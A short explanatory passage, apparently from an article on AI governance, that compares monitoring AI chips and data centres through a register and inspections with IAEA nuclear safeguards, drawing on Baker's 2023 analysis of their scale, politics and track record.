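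In some ways, chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear material. They have fewer suppliers, and AI data centres might need no more inspections than nuclear plants. Baker compared the IAEA's roughly 2,900 inspections a year with estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres of all kinds. Visiting 1,000 sites twice a year would take 2,000 inspections, fewer than the IAEA carries out. However, the number of data centres has grown since those estimates, and rules that covered groups of 17 chips would apply to far more places.

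The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker on politics. Baker notes that governments negotiated those inspections after clear demonstrations of what nuclear weapons could do, while some AI risks were still speculative when he wrote in 2023. Non-nuclear states also accepted inspections as part of a treaty that promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. An American register would ask foreign companies to report to the government that restricts their supplies, and would offer them little beyond continued access to chips.

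The IAEA's record is also mixed. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest form of nuclear safeguards, but the earlier form repeatedly missed undeclared plants because it concentrated on sites that governments reported, as a chip register would. According to Baker, the IAEA now finds suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. Investigators would probably have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and records of electricity use to find a data centre that its owner and suppliers had all kept off the chip register.
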